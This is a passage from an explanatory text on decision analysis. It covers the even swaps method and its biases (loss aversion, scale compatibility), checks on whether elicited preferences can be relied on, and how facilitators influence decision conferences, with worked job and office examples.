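Lombard dominates Pierpoint, so he drops Pierpoint. He also drops Parkway because Montana practically dominates it: Parkway's only advantage is that it rents for $50 a month less. He then lengthens Baranov's commute to 25 minutes in exchange for raising its share of nearby clients to 78%, which makes the three remaining commutes equal. To give every office B-level services, he adds $200 to Baranov's monthly rent and takes $100 off Montana's. Lombard now dominates Baranov, so he drops Baranov. He decides that he would pay $250 a month to enlarge Lombard to 950 square feet. With that added to its rent, Lombard is more expensive than Montana and has fewer clients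 nearby, so he rents Montana.

He needed four swaps. Making all five offices equal on everything but rent would have taken 13, even allowing for the ties in the table, so checking for dominated options after each step saves a lot of work.

Benjamin Franklin had a simpler version of the idea. According to *Making Decisions*, a set of university course slides, his procedure was to list pros and cons over a few days, give each a weight, and strike out a pro and a con that weighed the same. He then waited a few more days and acted on what was left. Franklin could only cancel reasons that happened to balance, whereas someone making an even swap adjusts one reason until it balances another.

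Even swaps avoid some of the trouble with weights because every question is about a definite amount. The woman can also value the hours from 10 to 14 more than those from 14 to 16 without drawing a value function. But the number of swaps grows with the number of options, while the number of weights depends only on the number of objectives. Every swap is also a matching question, and in the experiments on constructed preferences, people's answers to such questions differed from their direct choices.

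### When the order of the swaps decides

In theory, the choice and order of swaps make no difference. But the woman's calculation used the same price for an evening hour whether a job gained it or lost it. Suppose she would give up $2,000 for an hour gained but demand $3,000 for an hour lost. With learning already equal, the choice between A ($90,000, 10 hours) and B ($76,500, 16 hours) then depends on which job she adjusts to make the hours equal.

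| What she does | Job A | Job B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises A to 16 hours | $78,000 | $76,500 | A |
| Lowers B to 10 hours | $90,000 | $94,500 | B |

Psychologists call this loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Here it favours whichever job she alters. When A gains hours, she is reluctant to take much salary away from it, and when B loses hours, she adds a lot of salary to make up for them.

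Some of the gap between her two prices may be a real preference, since someone who already has free evenings may mind losing them more than she would have enjoyed gaining them. But this woman has none of the three jobs yet. B's 16 hours count as something to lose only because she happened to start from B's row in the table. A and B tie at $2,250 an hour, and one of her prices is above that and the other below, so she has learned only that the choice is close.

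The other bias in even swaps is scale compatibility, or the measuring stick bias, in which people give extra weight to the objective they answer in. It helped to explain the preference reversals with bets. Suppose the woman values an hour at exactly $2,000 and has no loss aversion, but gives 20% more weight to whichever objective she answers in. If she answers in dollars, she values an hour at about $1,670. Raising A to 16 hours then lowers its salary by $10,000 to $80,000, and A wins because B pays $76,500. If she answers in hours, she raises B's salary by $13,500 to match A's and decides how many evening hours B should lose in return. Because hours now have the extra weight, she takes away only 5.6, and B wins with 10.4 hours to A's 10.

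In an experiment that Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) report in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, different sequences of swaps systematically led people to different choices. They attributed this to loss aversion and scale compatibility, whose effects added up from one swap to the next, and estimated the size of each. *Path Dependency in the Even Swaps Method*, a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, also found that the sequence mattered and gave the same explanation.

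Both biases also appear in single tradeoffs. *Loss Aversion and Scale Compatibility in Two-Attribute Trade-Offs* (2002) found significant evidence of both in an experiment on medical decisions, even though the experiment was designed to make inconsistent answers less likely than in earlier work. The size of each bias varied from one tradeoff to another, so an analyst who measured a person's loss aversion about salary could not safely use the same figure to correct that person's answers about evenings.

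### Letting the biases cancel

A person can try to answer without bias, or she can arrange the questions so that the biases offset each other. The Aalto thesis tested the first approach by telling people to think about each tradeoff from two reference points. The woman, for example, would ask herself both what she would pay to gain six hours and what she would want for losing them. With that instruction, loss aversion no longer had a detectable effect. A similar instruction did not reduce scale compatibility, perhaps because it is easier to imagine having the other job than to stop thinking in dollars while naming a sum.

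Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020), in *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*, take the second approach and propose four techniques. These don't require the decision maker to change how she thinks, or anyone to adjust her numbers afterwards.

| Technique | In the job example |
|---|---|
| A virtual reference option | She moves every job to the level of an imaginary job with middling terms, so she alters all of them |
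| An auxiliary measuring stick | She gives every answer in days of holiday, which the three jobs offer equally |
| A rotating reference point | She changes A to match B on one objective, then B to match A on the next |
| A restart | She drops the weakest job and begins again with the original figures for the others |

With an imaginary job that has 13 evening hours, A gains three hours and its salary falls to $84,000, while B loses three and its salary rises to $85,500. B wins, as it would if she used $2,500, the average of her two prices. But the result depends on how many evening hours she gives the imaginary job, since B wins below 14.5 hours and A wins above that. The midpoint is a reasonable choice, but the jobs are too close for her to decide between them on that basis alone.

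The holiday technique works because extra weight on holiday shrinks every other difference in the same proportion, so no job benefits. A practical drawback is that a difference can come to far more days off than people are used to thinking about. If a day off is worth $300 to her, the $13,500 difference in pay between A and B is 45 days. Jenytin (2016), in a Finnish simulation study of even swaps, warns that people who can't choose their own measuring stick may be less sure of their answers.

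Analysts can use the same idea when they set weights from tradeoffs. In a numerical example from Lahtinen and Hämäläinen's conference talk *Path Dependence in Operational Research* (2016), three objectives matter equally to a person, but the bias doubles the apparent weight of whichever objective's units she answers in. She seems to care twice as much about the first objective as the second when she answers in units of the first, and twice as much about the second as the third when she answers in units of the second. Her weights come out as 4 : 2 : 1. If the analyst also has her compare the third with the first, answering in units of the third, she seems to care twice as much about the third. The three ratios multiply to 8, but consistent answers would multiply to 1. Dividing each ratio by 2 gives the correct weights, 1 : 1 : 1.

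The evidence for these techniques comes from simulations. In *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin simulated decision makers with known weights. The bias multiplied the weight of the measuring stick by 1.1, 1.3 or 1.5, and the weight of the objective being given up by 1, 1.2 or 1.4. Half of the settings also included random errors. Each simulated person chose among two, five or eight options with three, five or eight objectives, and the researchers counted how often the choice matched an unbiased person's.

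| Procedure | Matched the unbiased choice |
|---|---|
| Plain even swaps, with one real option as the reference throughout | 86% |
| Virtual reference | 92% |
| Virtual reference and auxiliary measuring stick | 94% |
| Pairs of options, with auxiliary measuring stick, rotating reference and restarts | 93% |
| Pairs of options, with auxiliary measuring stick, virtual reference and restarts | 98% |

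The plain method did better than the woman's example might suggest, because many of the random choices were not close. Its disadvantage grew with the number of objectives, since each extra objective adds swaps where bias can build up. The best procedure made no mistakes when there were no random errors, but it took about twice as many swaps as the others. Someone working alone might well prefer the virtual reference, which gave nearly half the improvement with little extra arithmetic.

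These figures probably overstate how well the techniques work, because the researchers designed the techniques to cancel two biases and then tested them on imaginary people who had exactly those two. Jenytin warns against fitting a procedure too closely to the biases in the model, since real people may have others. The imaginary people also had fixed weights, so there was a right answer to recover. If the woman is working out the value of an evening as she goes, the techniques can stop the order of the questions from favouring one job, but they can't recover a value she didn't already have.

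### What is known about people who use it

Software can take over some of an analyst's work. *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier* (Mustajoki and Hämäläinen, 2005) describes a program that models a person's preferences from the swaps she makes, then helps her identify options that are dominated for practical purposes, such as Parkway in the office example. Later software by the same researchers also looked for the shortest sequence of swaps. This makes the method less tiring, but the biases don't necessarily cancel in a short sequence. Jenytin therefore suggests that programs look for the shortest sequence in which the biases average out.

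The evidence that PrOACT or even swaps lead people to better decisions is thin. The experiments compared the choices people made through different sequences of swaps, and the simulations checked choices against weights the researchers made up. Neither kind of study shows whether someone who used the method was more satisfied with her office or her job a year later. The experiments on listing objectives support an early step of PrOACT but did not test the whole procedure.

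The thesis suggests that a short instruction can deal with loss aversion in single tradeoffs, but it failed to correct scale compatibility, much as earlier training failed to correct the splitting bias. Lahtinen and colleagues say that researchers can't test these techniques on real decision makers, and that even students find it cumbersome to work through the same problem with every technique. These limits seriously hinder comparing several routes in one person, who will remember her earlier answers, but they matter much less for testing whether the method helps at all. For that, researchers could teach PrOACT to a randomly chosen half of a group of job seekers and ask everyone a year later how the job had turned out.

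## Checking whether an elicited preference can be relied on

The choice between jobs A and B depends on what a weekly evening hour is worth to the woman. A is better at $2,000 a year, and B is better above $2,250. She arrived at $2,000 by answering an analyst's questions, and different questions might have led her to a different figure. If she had no figure in mind beforehand, she can't check $2,000 against an earlier figure, so she needs other ways to tell whether it is safe to act on.

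### A building code for preferences

Payne and colleagues say that measuring a constructed preference is more like architecture than archaeology. The preference is built during the measurement, so it is judged by whether it is sound rather than whether it has been described correctly. Their "building code" describes faults that can arise while someone is forming a preference and gives guidelines for reducing them. Faults of this kind include weights set without regard to the ranges, weights that grow when an objective is split, and a ranking that depends on the order of the even swaps. An analyst can find a contradiction in the woman's answers without knowing which job she ought to prefer.

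The code also depends on whether the purpose is design or prediction. Suppose a town surveys people about how they trade off bus fares against waiting times. If it wants to predict how many will leave their cars at home, its questions should resemble the real choice, including the hurry in which people make it. Removing a distortion from the survey makes the forecast worse if that distortion will still affect the real choice. If the town wants to design a service that people would support after thinking about it, it should remove as many distortions as it can.

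The same method can serve both aims when people will think hard before they act. *Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) describes a study that used a survey to predict, a year ahead, which colleges high school students would apply to. Before answering, some students got a list of college features and sample profiles, thought about their preferences and made a practice choice. Their answers predicted their real applications better than the other students' answers did.

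### Choosing and matching

In the road-safety experiment, most people chose the programme that saved more lives, but hardly any of the matching answers favoured it. The most important attribute weighs more heavily in choosing than in matching, which psychologists call the prominence effect.

Suppose pay matters most to the woman and two jobs offer the same learning. One pays $90,000 and leaves 10 evening hours a week. She says that a job with 16 evening hours would be just as good if it paid $78,000. The analyst then asks her to choose between these two jobs. She has just called them equal, so she should find it hard to choose, and a large group of people in her position should split about evenly. If the prominence effect is at work, most will take the $90,000 job.

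*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (Fischer, Carmon and colleagues, 1999) explains the effect by the goal of each task. When people choose, they try to tell the options apart, and the most important attribute gives them an easy reason to prefer one. When they match, they try to make the options equal, so they have to consider how large each difference is.

Matching has its own bias towards whatever units the person answers in, so this explanation doesn't make matching the correct method. To find out which method is more accurate, researchers need to test both on people whose preferences they already know.

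### Tests with a right answer

Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, solved this problem by asking people to express someone else's preferences. They told 80 MBA students to imagine working for a ski holiday company. Bar charts showed how much the company valued each level of five attributes, such as price and slope quality. After some training, and with the charts still in view, the students used these values to choose the best of three trips, rate single trips from 1 to 9, and name the price (or, for some students, the slope quality or the wait at the lift) that would make two trips equally good. The students earned more money the closer their answers came to the company's values.

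The researchers then worked out the weights that the students' answers implied. In a second study, with 60 students, the values were harder to apply because the step from the worst level to the middle could be worth more or less than the step from the middle to the best.

| | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the weight of the most important attribute, first study | −7% | −9% | +46% |
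| The same, second study | −9% | −21% | +23% |
| Error in the weight of going from the worst level to the middle one, first study | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| The same, second study | +30% | +21% | −5% |
| Students' confidence in their answers (0 to 100), first study | 63 | 57 | 43 |

The prominence effect did not appear. If anything, the students gave the most important attribute too little weight when they chose, and they weighted the top few attributes too equally. Huber and colleagues suggest this was because there were five attributes instead of the usual two, the students were acting for someone else, and the charts kept every attribute in view. When matching, the students gave far too much weight to the attribute they were answering in. That attribute was always the most important one, so the matching results alone can't show whether the extra weight came from its importance or from its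 use in the answer.

Choosing and rating erred differently, by exaggerating the importance of avoiding bad levels. When someone chooses for herself, nobody can tell whether this is a mistake or bad outcomes really do hurt her that much. These students were working from values shown on a screen, so the exaggeration was a mistake.

The students also felt most confident about their choices, where this error was largest, and least confident about matching, which was accurate except for the attribute they answered in. The woman's certainty is therefore a poor guide to whether her answers are sound. Her task is also harder than theirs, because she has to work out her values before she can express them.

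Huber and colleagues wondered whether similar training would help people who are choosing for themselves. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, a 2013 article in *Decision Analysis*, describes such training. Decision makers first apply values they are given to an unrelated problem, then practise on a familiar decision of their own, and finally turn to the decision at hand. Two managers of oyster habitats went through all three steps, and their weights appeared to be free of the prominence effect.

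With only two people, this shows that the procedure can be carried out, but it gives very little evidence about whether it works. Even without the training, the managers might not have shown the effect, since the MBA students didn't show it either.

### Making answers less sensitive to their surroundings

Carlson and Bond tested a much quicker kind of preparation. They had students choose between backpacks, beach resorts or hotels, and varied something that should not have mattered. They decorated the page with dollar bills or clouds, asked which booking to keep or which to cancel, or added a third hotel that was plainly worse than one of the other two. Some students first read a list of possible features, such as backpack materials, without learning which product had which. In a fourth study, some students wrote the list themselves.

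| What the researchers varied | Option | Share choosing it, no list | Share choosing it, list first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar bills or clouds on the page | Cheaper backpack | 47% or 11% | 7% or 29% |
| Asked to keep or to cancel a booking | Resort with no extremes | 64% or 44% | 64% or 60% |
| Third hotel present or absent | Hotel that is better than the third | 79% or 55% | 75% or 82% |
| The same, with students writing the list | Hotel that is better than the third | 76% or 56% | 61% or 58% |

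In every study, the irrelevant change significantly affected students without a list but not those with one. The backpack result is the least convincing, because the groups averaged only 17 people and the gap reversed instead of disappearing.

The third study shows why agreement between answers is not enough reason to rely on a preference. Among students who saw only two hotels, 55% of those without a list chose the hotel in the table, compared with 82% of those who had read one. That 27-point difference is larger than the 24-point effect of adding a third hotel. The list made the answers consistent with each other, but it may also have produced the level at which they agreed. When students wrote their own lists, the share among those who saw two hotels rose only from 56% to 58%. This is a reason to have people write down features themselves before seeing anyone else's list, as with objectives.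 Carlson and Bond acknowledge that they tested consistency only across groups and can't say whether the preferences were better.

A person's leaning toward one option can also affect her answers. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of jobs before they saw any offers, again just after they chose between two imaginary offers, and once more a week later. One job had a higher salary and more holiday, and the other had a private office and a commute of 18 minutes instead of 35. After choosing, students liked the features of their chosen job more and those of the other job less. Their importance ratings for the attributes on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6 out of 8. Earlier experiments had found that such shifts happen mostly before the decision, so they are not just excuses made afterwards.

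A week later, the desirability ratings had returned to about their original level, and in a second experiment with 82 students the shift faded within 15 minutes. Simon and colleagues conclude that such changes help people make the decision and then disappear. This is less clear for the importance ratings, which are closer to an analyst's weights. Ratings for the attributes that had dropped to 4.6 recovered only to 4.75, although the attributes favouring the chosen job also became less important, which closed much of the gap between the two groups.

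If the woman already leans towards A when the analyst asks for her weights, she will probably choose weights that favour A, and the model will rank A first. This ranking would support her preference more strongly if she had set the weights before she knew the offers.

### Five checks

These experiments and the earlier ones suggest some checks that an analyst, or a careful person working alone, can make.

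| Check | In the job example | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in two ways | She answers once in dollars and once in evening hours, then chooses between two jobs she has called equal | Extra weight on the units of the answer, and the prominence effect | Errors that affect every answer, such as a forgotten objective |
| Reverse the order | She starts from job B instead of job A | Dependence on the first number or job she considers | Biases that don't depend on order |
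| Show the implied tradeoffs | "You value one evening hour a week at $2,000 a year" | Weights she would not defend, including many caused by range neglect or splitting | Wrong figures that sound reasonable |
| Let her reconcile | She sees two conflicting answers and explains which she would keep | Misunderstood questions and answers she has no reason for | Deference to the analyst |
| Ask again later | She repeats a few questions after a week, without seeing her old answers | Weights that shifted to fit a job she was leaning towards | Biases that are the same every time |

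Suppose she says, as before, that a job with 16 evening hours and $78,000 is as good as one with 10 hours and $90,000. This values an hour at $2,000. The analyst later asks how many hours a $78,000 job would need to match the $90,000 one, and she says 15. Five hours are now worth $12,000, or $2,400 each. Job A is better by $1,500 at $2,000 an hour, and job B is better by $900 at $2,400. She probably gives extra weight to whichever unit she answers in, so the value she would give without this bias is likely between the two. That range includes $2,250, where the jobs tie.

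The same inconsistency would not change the decision if A led by $10,000. An analyst should therefore work out how large a discrepancy would have to be to change the decision, and spend the woman's time on the discrepancies that are large enough.

Reversing the order works better with many people than with one. In a survey, the researcher can give each order to half the respondents and compare the averages. The woman will remember her first answers and may repeat them to be consistent, so the analyst should change the figures or leave time between the two rounds.

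Showing her the implied tradeoff takes little effort, and converting it to a different unit can help. If she works 48 weeks a year, $2,000 for a weekly hour comes to about $42 an hour. Job A pays about $47 an hour for a 40-hour week. She may find it reasonable to value an evening hour slightly below her pay, or she may realise that she would never work an extra evening for $50. But the comparison could also lead someone with no view of her own to settle near $47.

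Reconciling the answers is the check most open to abuse. Most of the students who reversed their preferences between bets changed an answer when the experimenter pressed them, which shows that people can be talked into consistency. The analyst should ask for her reasons before saying which job each answer favours. Deciding the number of rounds beforehand also helps, because an analyst who stops when the figures look right is using his own judgement in place of hers.

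### What there is to be accurate about

Slovic compares three views of preferences to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and represents the view that people have values much as they have a body temperature, and report them with some error. The second calls them as they are, and represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", and represents the view that asking people about their values often creates them. Slovic thinks the research fits the third view best.

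If the woman has a fixed value for an evening hour, her two prices, $2,000 and $2,400, are imperfect measurements of it, and averaging them makes sense. If she is forming the value as she answers, she has no more reason to accept the average than either of the original prices.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize the common practice in economics of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly. They argue that this assumes a rational agent with a complete set of preferences exists inside her, hidden by psychological errors. The objection is fair against any formula that claims to recover a person's true weights, but it has less force against an analyst who points out an inconsistency and leaves the person to decide what to do about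 it.

Her own approval doesn't settle the matter either. Sunstein (2017) discusses the idea that a nudge, which steers people without removing any of their options, should make them better off as judged by themselves. He asks whether to count their judgement before or after the nudge, since the nudge may have changed what they like. The same problem arises in an interview. If the analyst's questions led her to care more about evenings, she may be glad she chose B even though she would not have wanted it a month earlier.

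Consistency checks can't fill this gap. They rule out sets of answers that contradict each other, but many consistent sets remain. She could value an evening hour at $500 or at $5,000 and answer every question in agreement with that value.

The remaining answers are still not equally good. They rest partly on facts, such as how often people in job B get home early, and she can be wrong about those. She has also presumably had busy months and quiet ones, and a price of $500 may not fit what she did to protect her evenings then. Kivetz and colleagues have a point here, since someone who has lived with a tradeoff probably comes to the interview with a disposition that her answers may or may not match. A person asked for the first time to weigh oyster reefs against public money may have much less of one, and the checks can show little more than whether her answers are consistent with each other.

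## Running a decision conference and the facilitator's influence

Many decisions belong to a group whose members disagree about the scores and weights. In a decision conference, the people responsible for a decision meet, usually for two or three days, and build a model of it together with a facilitator's guidance. They make the same kinds of judgement as the woman choosing a job, but aloud in front of colleagues and mostly in answer to the facilitator's questions.

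Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst at the London School of Economics, says in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (2025) that decision conferences began by accident at Decisions and Designs, a consulting firm in Washington. Its technical director, Cameron Peterson, had invited the head of Westinghouse's elevator division to a workshop and expected him to bring a small team, but about 20 managers came. Peterson worked with all of them for three days, his colleagues wrote up the results in the evenings, and everyone went home with a report they had agreed on. Phillips later adopted the format and developed much of its theory.

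### Two or three days in one room

Before the meeting, the client, normally the person accountable for the decision, sends each participant a calling note that explains the meeting's purpose, likely stages and what information to bring. LSE describes conferences as live working sessions with no prepared presentations or fixed agenda. Phillips (1991), in *Decision conferencing*, says participants talk to each other as they would in an ordinary meeting. They do not touch the computer; the facilitator's team enters their judgements into the model and displays the results.

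The group starts with the context, especially what is making the decision maker uneasy. It then frames the problem, which includes deciding whether the model needs objectives and weights, probabilities, or both. Next, it assigns the scores, weights and probabilities. Where members cannot agree on a figure, they settle on one for a "base case" and keep the others for testing. On the last day they change the disputed figures to see whether the result changes, and then agree on what to do next. The facilitator watches the time throughout so that the group can complete the last stages.

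The group aims for a requisite model rather than a perfect one. *A theory of requisite decision models* (Phillips, 1984) calls a model requisite when its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. Phillips has since given two signs that a group has reached this point. Working on the model gives the participants no new intuitions, and the accountable decision maker no longer feels uneasy.

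His first published case, *Requisite decision modelling* (1982), shows how a group can finish without agreeing on the inputs. A British manufacturer's best-selling product had nearly killed a user, and the managing director feared that the government would ban it. Over 11 months, the board had repeatedly refused to change the design. Phillips interviewed the managers and drew a decision tree, a diagram of choices and uncertain events, with 50 paths. One of the uncertainties was whether the launch of a new product would go smoothly. The managers put the chance of that at 0.6. A smooth launch was worth £88.8 million and the old product £77.2 million. Phillips also gives the expected value of the new product, £81.6 million, which implies that a troubled launch was worth £70.8 million:

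0.6 × 88.8 + 0.4 × 70.8 = 81.6

The new product stays ahead as long as the chance of a smooth launch is above about 0.36. Three directors each disputed some of the probabilities. The old product came out ahead only if the board accepted all three sets of changes, and no director believed all three, so the board approved the new product.

That is a sensible way to handle disagreement, but it works best when the doubts are unrelated. If each doubter independently had an even chance of being right, all three would be right one time in eight. If all three doubts came from the same fear about the market, the chance could be as high as one in two, even though no director held all three doubts.

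Phillips's two signs for stopping also have a weakness, because both depend on how people feel. People may have no new intuitions on the third afternoon because they are tired. The decision maker's unease may disappear because the model's results now match what he wanted. Robb Wilmot, who ran the computer company ICL, had to allocate £200 million to alternatives to mainframe computers. A few days after his conference, he went to LSE to try other assumptions in the model. When he disliked the result of one change, he went back to the original model and tried another. Suddenly he said, "OK, you can close the computer. Now I know what to do." Phillips never learned what he decided. Wilmot may have understood his problem much better, or he may have found assumptions that suited him, and his relief would look the same either way.

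### Keeping out of the content

A later chapter, also called *Decision conferencing*, describes the ideal facilitator as impartial, guiding the group through the stages without contributing to the content of the discussion. The group supplies the options, scores and weights.

Phillips draws on Edgar Schein's work on consultants to explain the facilitator's role. In Schein's account, a consultant can act as an expert who gives clients information, a doctor who diagnoses the problem and prescribes a cure, or a process consultant who helps clients solve the problem themselves. Phillips thinks facilitators should be process consultants because they know too little about the organisation to choose for it and will not have to answer for the choice. A group that expects the facilitator to do its thinking also becomes dependent on the facilitator. In *Facilitated modelling in operational research*,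 Franco and Montibeller (2010) similarly distinguish an expert mode, in which the consultant builds a model alone and returns with a recommendation, from a facilitated mode, in which consultant and client do all the work together.

Phillips describes a company that tried both a consultants' study and a decision conference when deciding whether to build a new factory. It first paid consultants a substantial sum to interview its managers and recommend the best course of action, but told Phillips that the consultants had not dealt with the real problem. At the decision conference, the managers compared a new factory, a refurbished one and no change, using weights that depended on where the market was heading. They preferred refurbishment and soon carried it out. The comparison is suggestive, but the earlier study had already informed the managers, and Phillips ran the conference himself.

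Some of a facilitator's interventions leave the content of the discussion alone. At a conference on sharing a budget among teams developing new drugs, two team leaders began shaking their fingers at each other across a table. Phillips told everyone to stop and discuss how well they were doing at the task. After a silence, somebody said, "Not very well." The group talked about it for 10 or 15 minutes, then went back to the budget and worked constructively.

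In another case, Phillips shaped the content without noticing. A healthcare company wanted to compare the main agents that enhance magnetic resonance images. The experts agreed on the data for two favourable effects and six unfavourable ones, but could not agree on weights, because these depended on the patient's age, condition and much else. Phillips asked them to consider a typical patient, so they invented one and set the weights. He was ready to stop there, but the experts objected that the model would not apply to all or even some of their patients. He eventually realised that he had taken the idea of an "average patient" from his work for drug regulators, who approve medicines for whole populations, whereas radiologists choose for one person at a time. The experts then described eight types of patient, each with its own weights.

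Asking about a typical patient would have determined whose interests the weights expressed, even though it sounds like help with procedure. The experts rejected the question only because they knew enough to see the problem. A group of managers or residents might have accepted it.

### Decisions hidden in the procedure

Phillips adopts Schein's principle that everything a facilitator does, including saying nothing, is an intervention. His ideal is impartiality between the participants, but a facilitator can be fair to everyone in the room while the arrangements for the conference favour one result.

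| Choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Who attends | Only the people present score the options and set the weights |
| What counts as an option | An option that nobody enters in the model cannot win |
| The order of objectives | Early items can narrow what people think of next, as sample objectives did for students listing their own |
| The wording of scales | Counting deaths and counting years of life lost can rank the same options differently |
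| Whose remarks go into the model | A concern that the facilitator leaves out gets no weight |
| When discussion stops | The imaging experts had one set of weights when Phillips was ready to stop, and later had eight |

The client usually decides who attends by sending the calling note, so a facilitator who accepts the guest list also accepts the client's view of whose concerns matter. *A theory of requisite decision models* lists three conditions that make an adequate model more likely, among others: a variety of views among the participants, a neutral specialist, and good use of argument between opposing sides. The first condition gives the facilitator a reason to question the list.

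The options a group considers often depend on the facilitator as well. At one conference, a company's marketers praised a new product and its accountants called it too expensive to develop. The facilitator challenged them to find a way to keep the advantages and cut the cost, and they came up with a new option, sharing the cost and the profits with an outside organisation. The idea was theirs, but they were looking for a compromise because the facilitator had asked for one. He could instead have asked what else the company might do with the money.

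The facilitator's summaries also influence the group in ways that are hard to see. Phillips recommends summarizing often and saving the summaries on the computer, which later helps the facilitator write the report. The summaries keep the group together, but they also make the facilitator's memory of the discussion the official record.

### What happens in the room

Facilitators' own accounts cannot show how often they steer a group, because they report only what they noticed. Tavella and Franco (2014), in *Dynamics of group knowledge production in facilitated modelling workshops*, instead used a recording of a workshop. Eleven people from a British organisation that grows and distributes local food spent two days redesigning the organisation with an outside facilitator. He used the Viable System Model, which divides an organisation into five functions, such as doing the basic work and settling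 conflicts between units. He helped the group build a model, much as a facilitator does in a decision conference, although this group set no weights.

The researchers selected 17 passages in which somebody drew a new distinction, and coded what each speaker was doing, such as proposing, challenging or appealing to experience. In nine passages the group produced a new idea, and in six it combined what members already knew. In the other two, speakers mostly defended their positions.

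In one of the successful passages, the facilitator used his authority to propose weekly meetings that would include the board, like those at a similar organisation he had worked with, but the group changed his proposal. A participant objected that board members were busy. The facilitator suggested giving them three days to respond, the participant suggested sending them minutes instead, and the group settled on a short list of actions.

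The discussion of line management went differently. The facilitator said that the model coordinated people through meetings and did not need line managers. A participant repeatedly asked what would happen if someone did a job badly and was good at hiding it. The facilitator replied that small teams generally work very well and mentioned the same earlier client. The participant finally said that it was OK, and the group took no action. By referring to the model, the facilitator could present his own opinion about managing people as a feature of the method.

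All 15 cooperative passages fed into the workshop's results, and neither of the other two did. This link within one meeting does not show that the facilitator caused the difference, since line management may have been a more divisive subject. A different facilitator might have written a supervision procedure into the plan, or the organisation might have managed well without one. The two passages also do not show how common such exchanges were in the whole workshop, because the researchers looked closely only at passages that contained a new distinction.

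The other work on influence is more general. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen call the actual sequence of steps in a modelling project its "path", and an outcome path dependent when it depends on that sequence. The choices they list that can change the path include who joins the team, how it frames the problem and how it divides the problem into parts. They also list ways modellers get stuck, such as applying the one technique they know, looking for confirmation of an early idea, and refusing to abandon an approach they have already invested in. Their experiment with even swaps demonstrated path dependence, but only in individuals and over a short part of an analysis. For whole projects, they rely mainly on argument and examples.

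The remedies for bias in Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's review include reframing questions, training decision makers and calibrating judgements. These are mainly meant to improve the participants' answers. If the analyst brings the assumption of an average patient into the analysis, someone needs to question it.

Franco, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2021, *Taking stock of behavioural OR*) searched 30 years of mainstream operational research journals for studies of how people behave when they use the field's methods. They excluded applications whose findings were purely anecdotal or self-reported, and kept 79 of 4,677 papers. That is a small number for a subject that covers laboratory tasks, software and meetings, and in which facilitation is only one of eight themes. The proportion kept means little, since most of the other papers were presumably about something else.

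How a facilitator can influence a group is well documented, but the size of that influence is not. Experiments show that the order, wording and layout of questions change individuals' weights. The transcript and the imaging case show that a facilitator's assumptions can enter a group's model or keep something out of it, but not how often this changes the final decision. To measure that, researchers could give the same problem to many similar groups, assign facilitators at random, and see whether decisions differ more between groups with different facilitators than between groups with the same one.

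### Whether conferences lead to better decisions

Participants and clients often praise decision conferences. LSE's *Revolutionising decision-making in complex multi-stakeholder contexts* quotes a NATO admiral, Richard Leaman, who called the method the perfect tool "to take the politics out of the debate". Phillips reports that groups leave with a shared understanding, a sense of common purpose and some commitment to act. These are real benefits if the alternative is 11 months of rejected proposals. But an admiral who gets a coherent five-year programme is less likely than some others to notice whose objections the process left out.

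Participants' satisfaction is also weak evidence of better thinking. De Gooyert (2023) suggests that workshop participants may have an illusion of productivity, much as people believe they produce more ideas in a brainstorming group than by working alone and pooling the results. He and four colleagues had earlier compared the changes of mind and consensus that participants experienced in facilitated modelling with what the researchers observed. This is the right comparison because a group can feel united while its members still mean different things.

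*Decision Development in Facilitated Modelling Workshops* (Franco and Rouwette, 2011) describes the literature as full of in-depth case studies. Tavella and Franco add that such studies typically rest on the impressions of the facilitator, the participants or both. Their own follow-up also relied on impressions. They exchanged e-mails with the facilitator and two units, and talked informally to five participants, who were positive. Some researchers take measurements before and after a workshop, which Franco and colleagues say is common in system dynamics, a neighbouring field that models feedback over time. These measurements show whether views changed, but they cannot show whether the model changed them without a second group that met for the same length of time and had no model. The call for stricter tests in *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* applies to decision conferences too.

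Evidence of better decisions is harder to interpret. In a drug company's conferences, project teams proposed options for 12 products, and the model picked the combination with the most benefit for the money. Phillips reports that this combination had a probability-weighted net present value $1.37 billion higher than the current plan's, for the same cost. But this is a difference between two estimates, and net present value was one of the three criteria the model used to choose. Choosing the options with the highest estimates also tends to favor overestimated ones. Some of the gain is probably real, given how the company had allocated money before, but only the drugs' later results could show how much.

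A decision's outcome sometimes does not show whether the analysis behind it was good. In 2009, a small team at the European Medicines Agency held a decision conference on whether to approve swine flu vaccines at the end of September, with incomplete trial data, or wait a month. The model's estimate was about 216,500 expected deaths and serious illnesses if the agency approved the vaccines in September and 291,500 if it waited until October. Waiting would have been better only if the chance of a moderate pandemic, given the delay, were above 0.84, which nobody at the meeting believed. The agency approved the vaccines in September. The pandemic turned out to be milder than that of 1918, but one mild pandemic does not show that the probabilities in the model were wrong. Phillips claims only that the model helped the agency justify an early approval.

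### Limiting the influence, or using it openly

Facilitators can reduce their influence in several ways. Two facilitators can share the role, as in strategic options work. After several projects with the same organisation, Phillips has sometimes hired an outside consultant to review his facilitation. He also gives participants a written report, which lets them dispute a summary, though they can dispute only what it includes.

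Lahtinen and Hämäläinen suggest checkpoints where the group can revise its approach, and ask what happens if it starts from a different point. In a conference, the facilitator could go through the objectives in reverse order on the second day and compare the weights with those from the first. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen also propose a devil's advocate team to challenge the main team's assumptions, or several teams that work on the same problem independently. Lahtinen (2017) recommends considering two parallel processes for important problems, and setting money aside in case a project has to change direction or start again. A second team is the strongest of these checks because it can expose an assumption that everyone on the first team shared. It is also the most expensive, and it will miss any assumption that both teams share.

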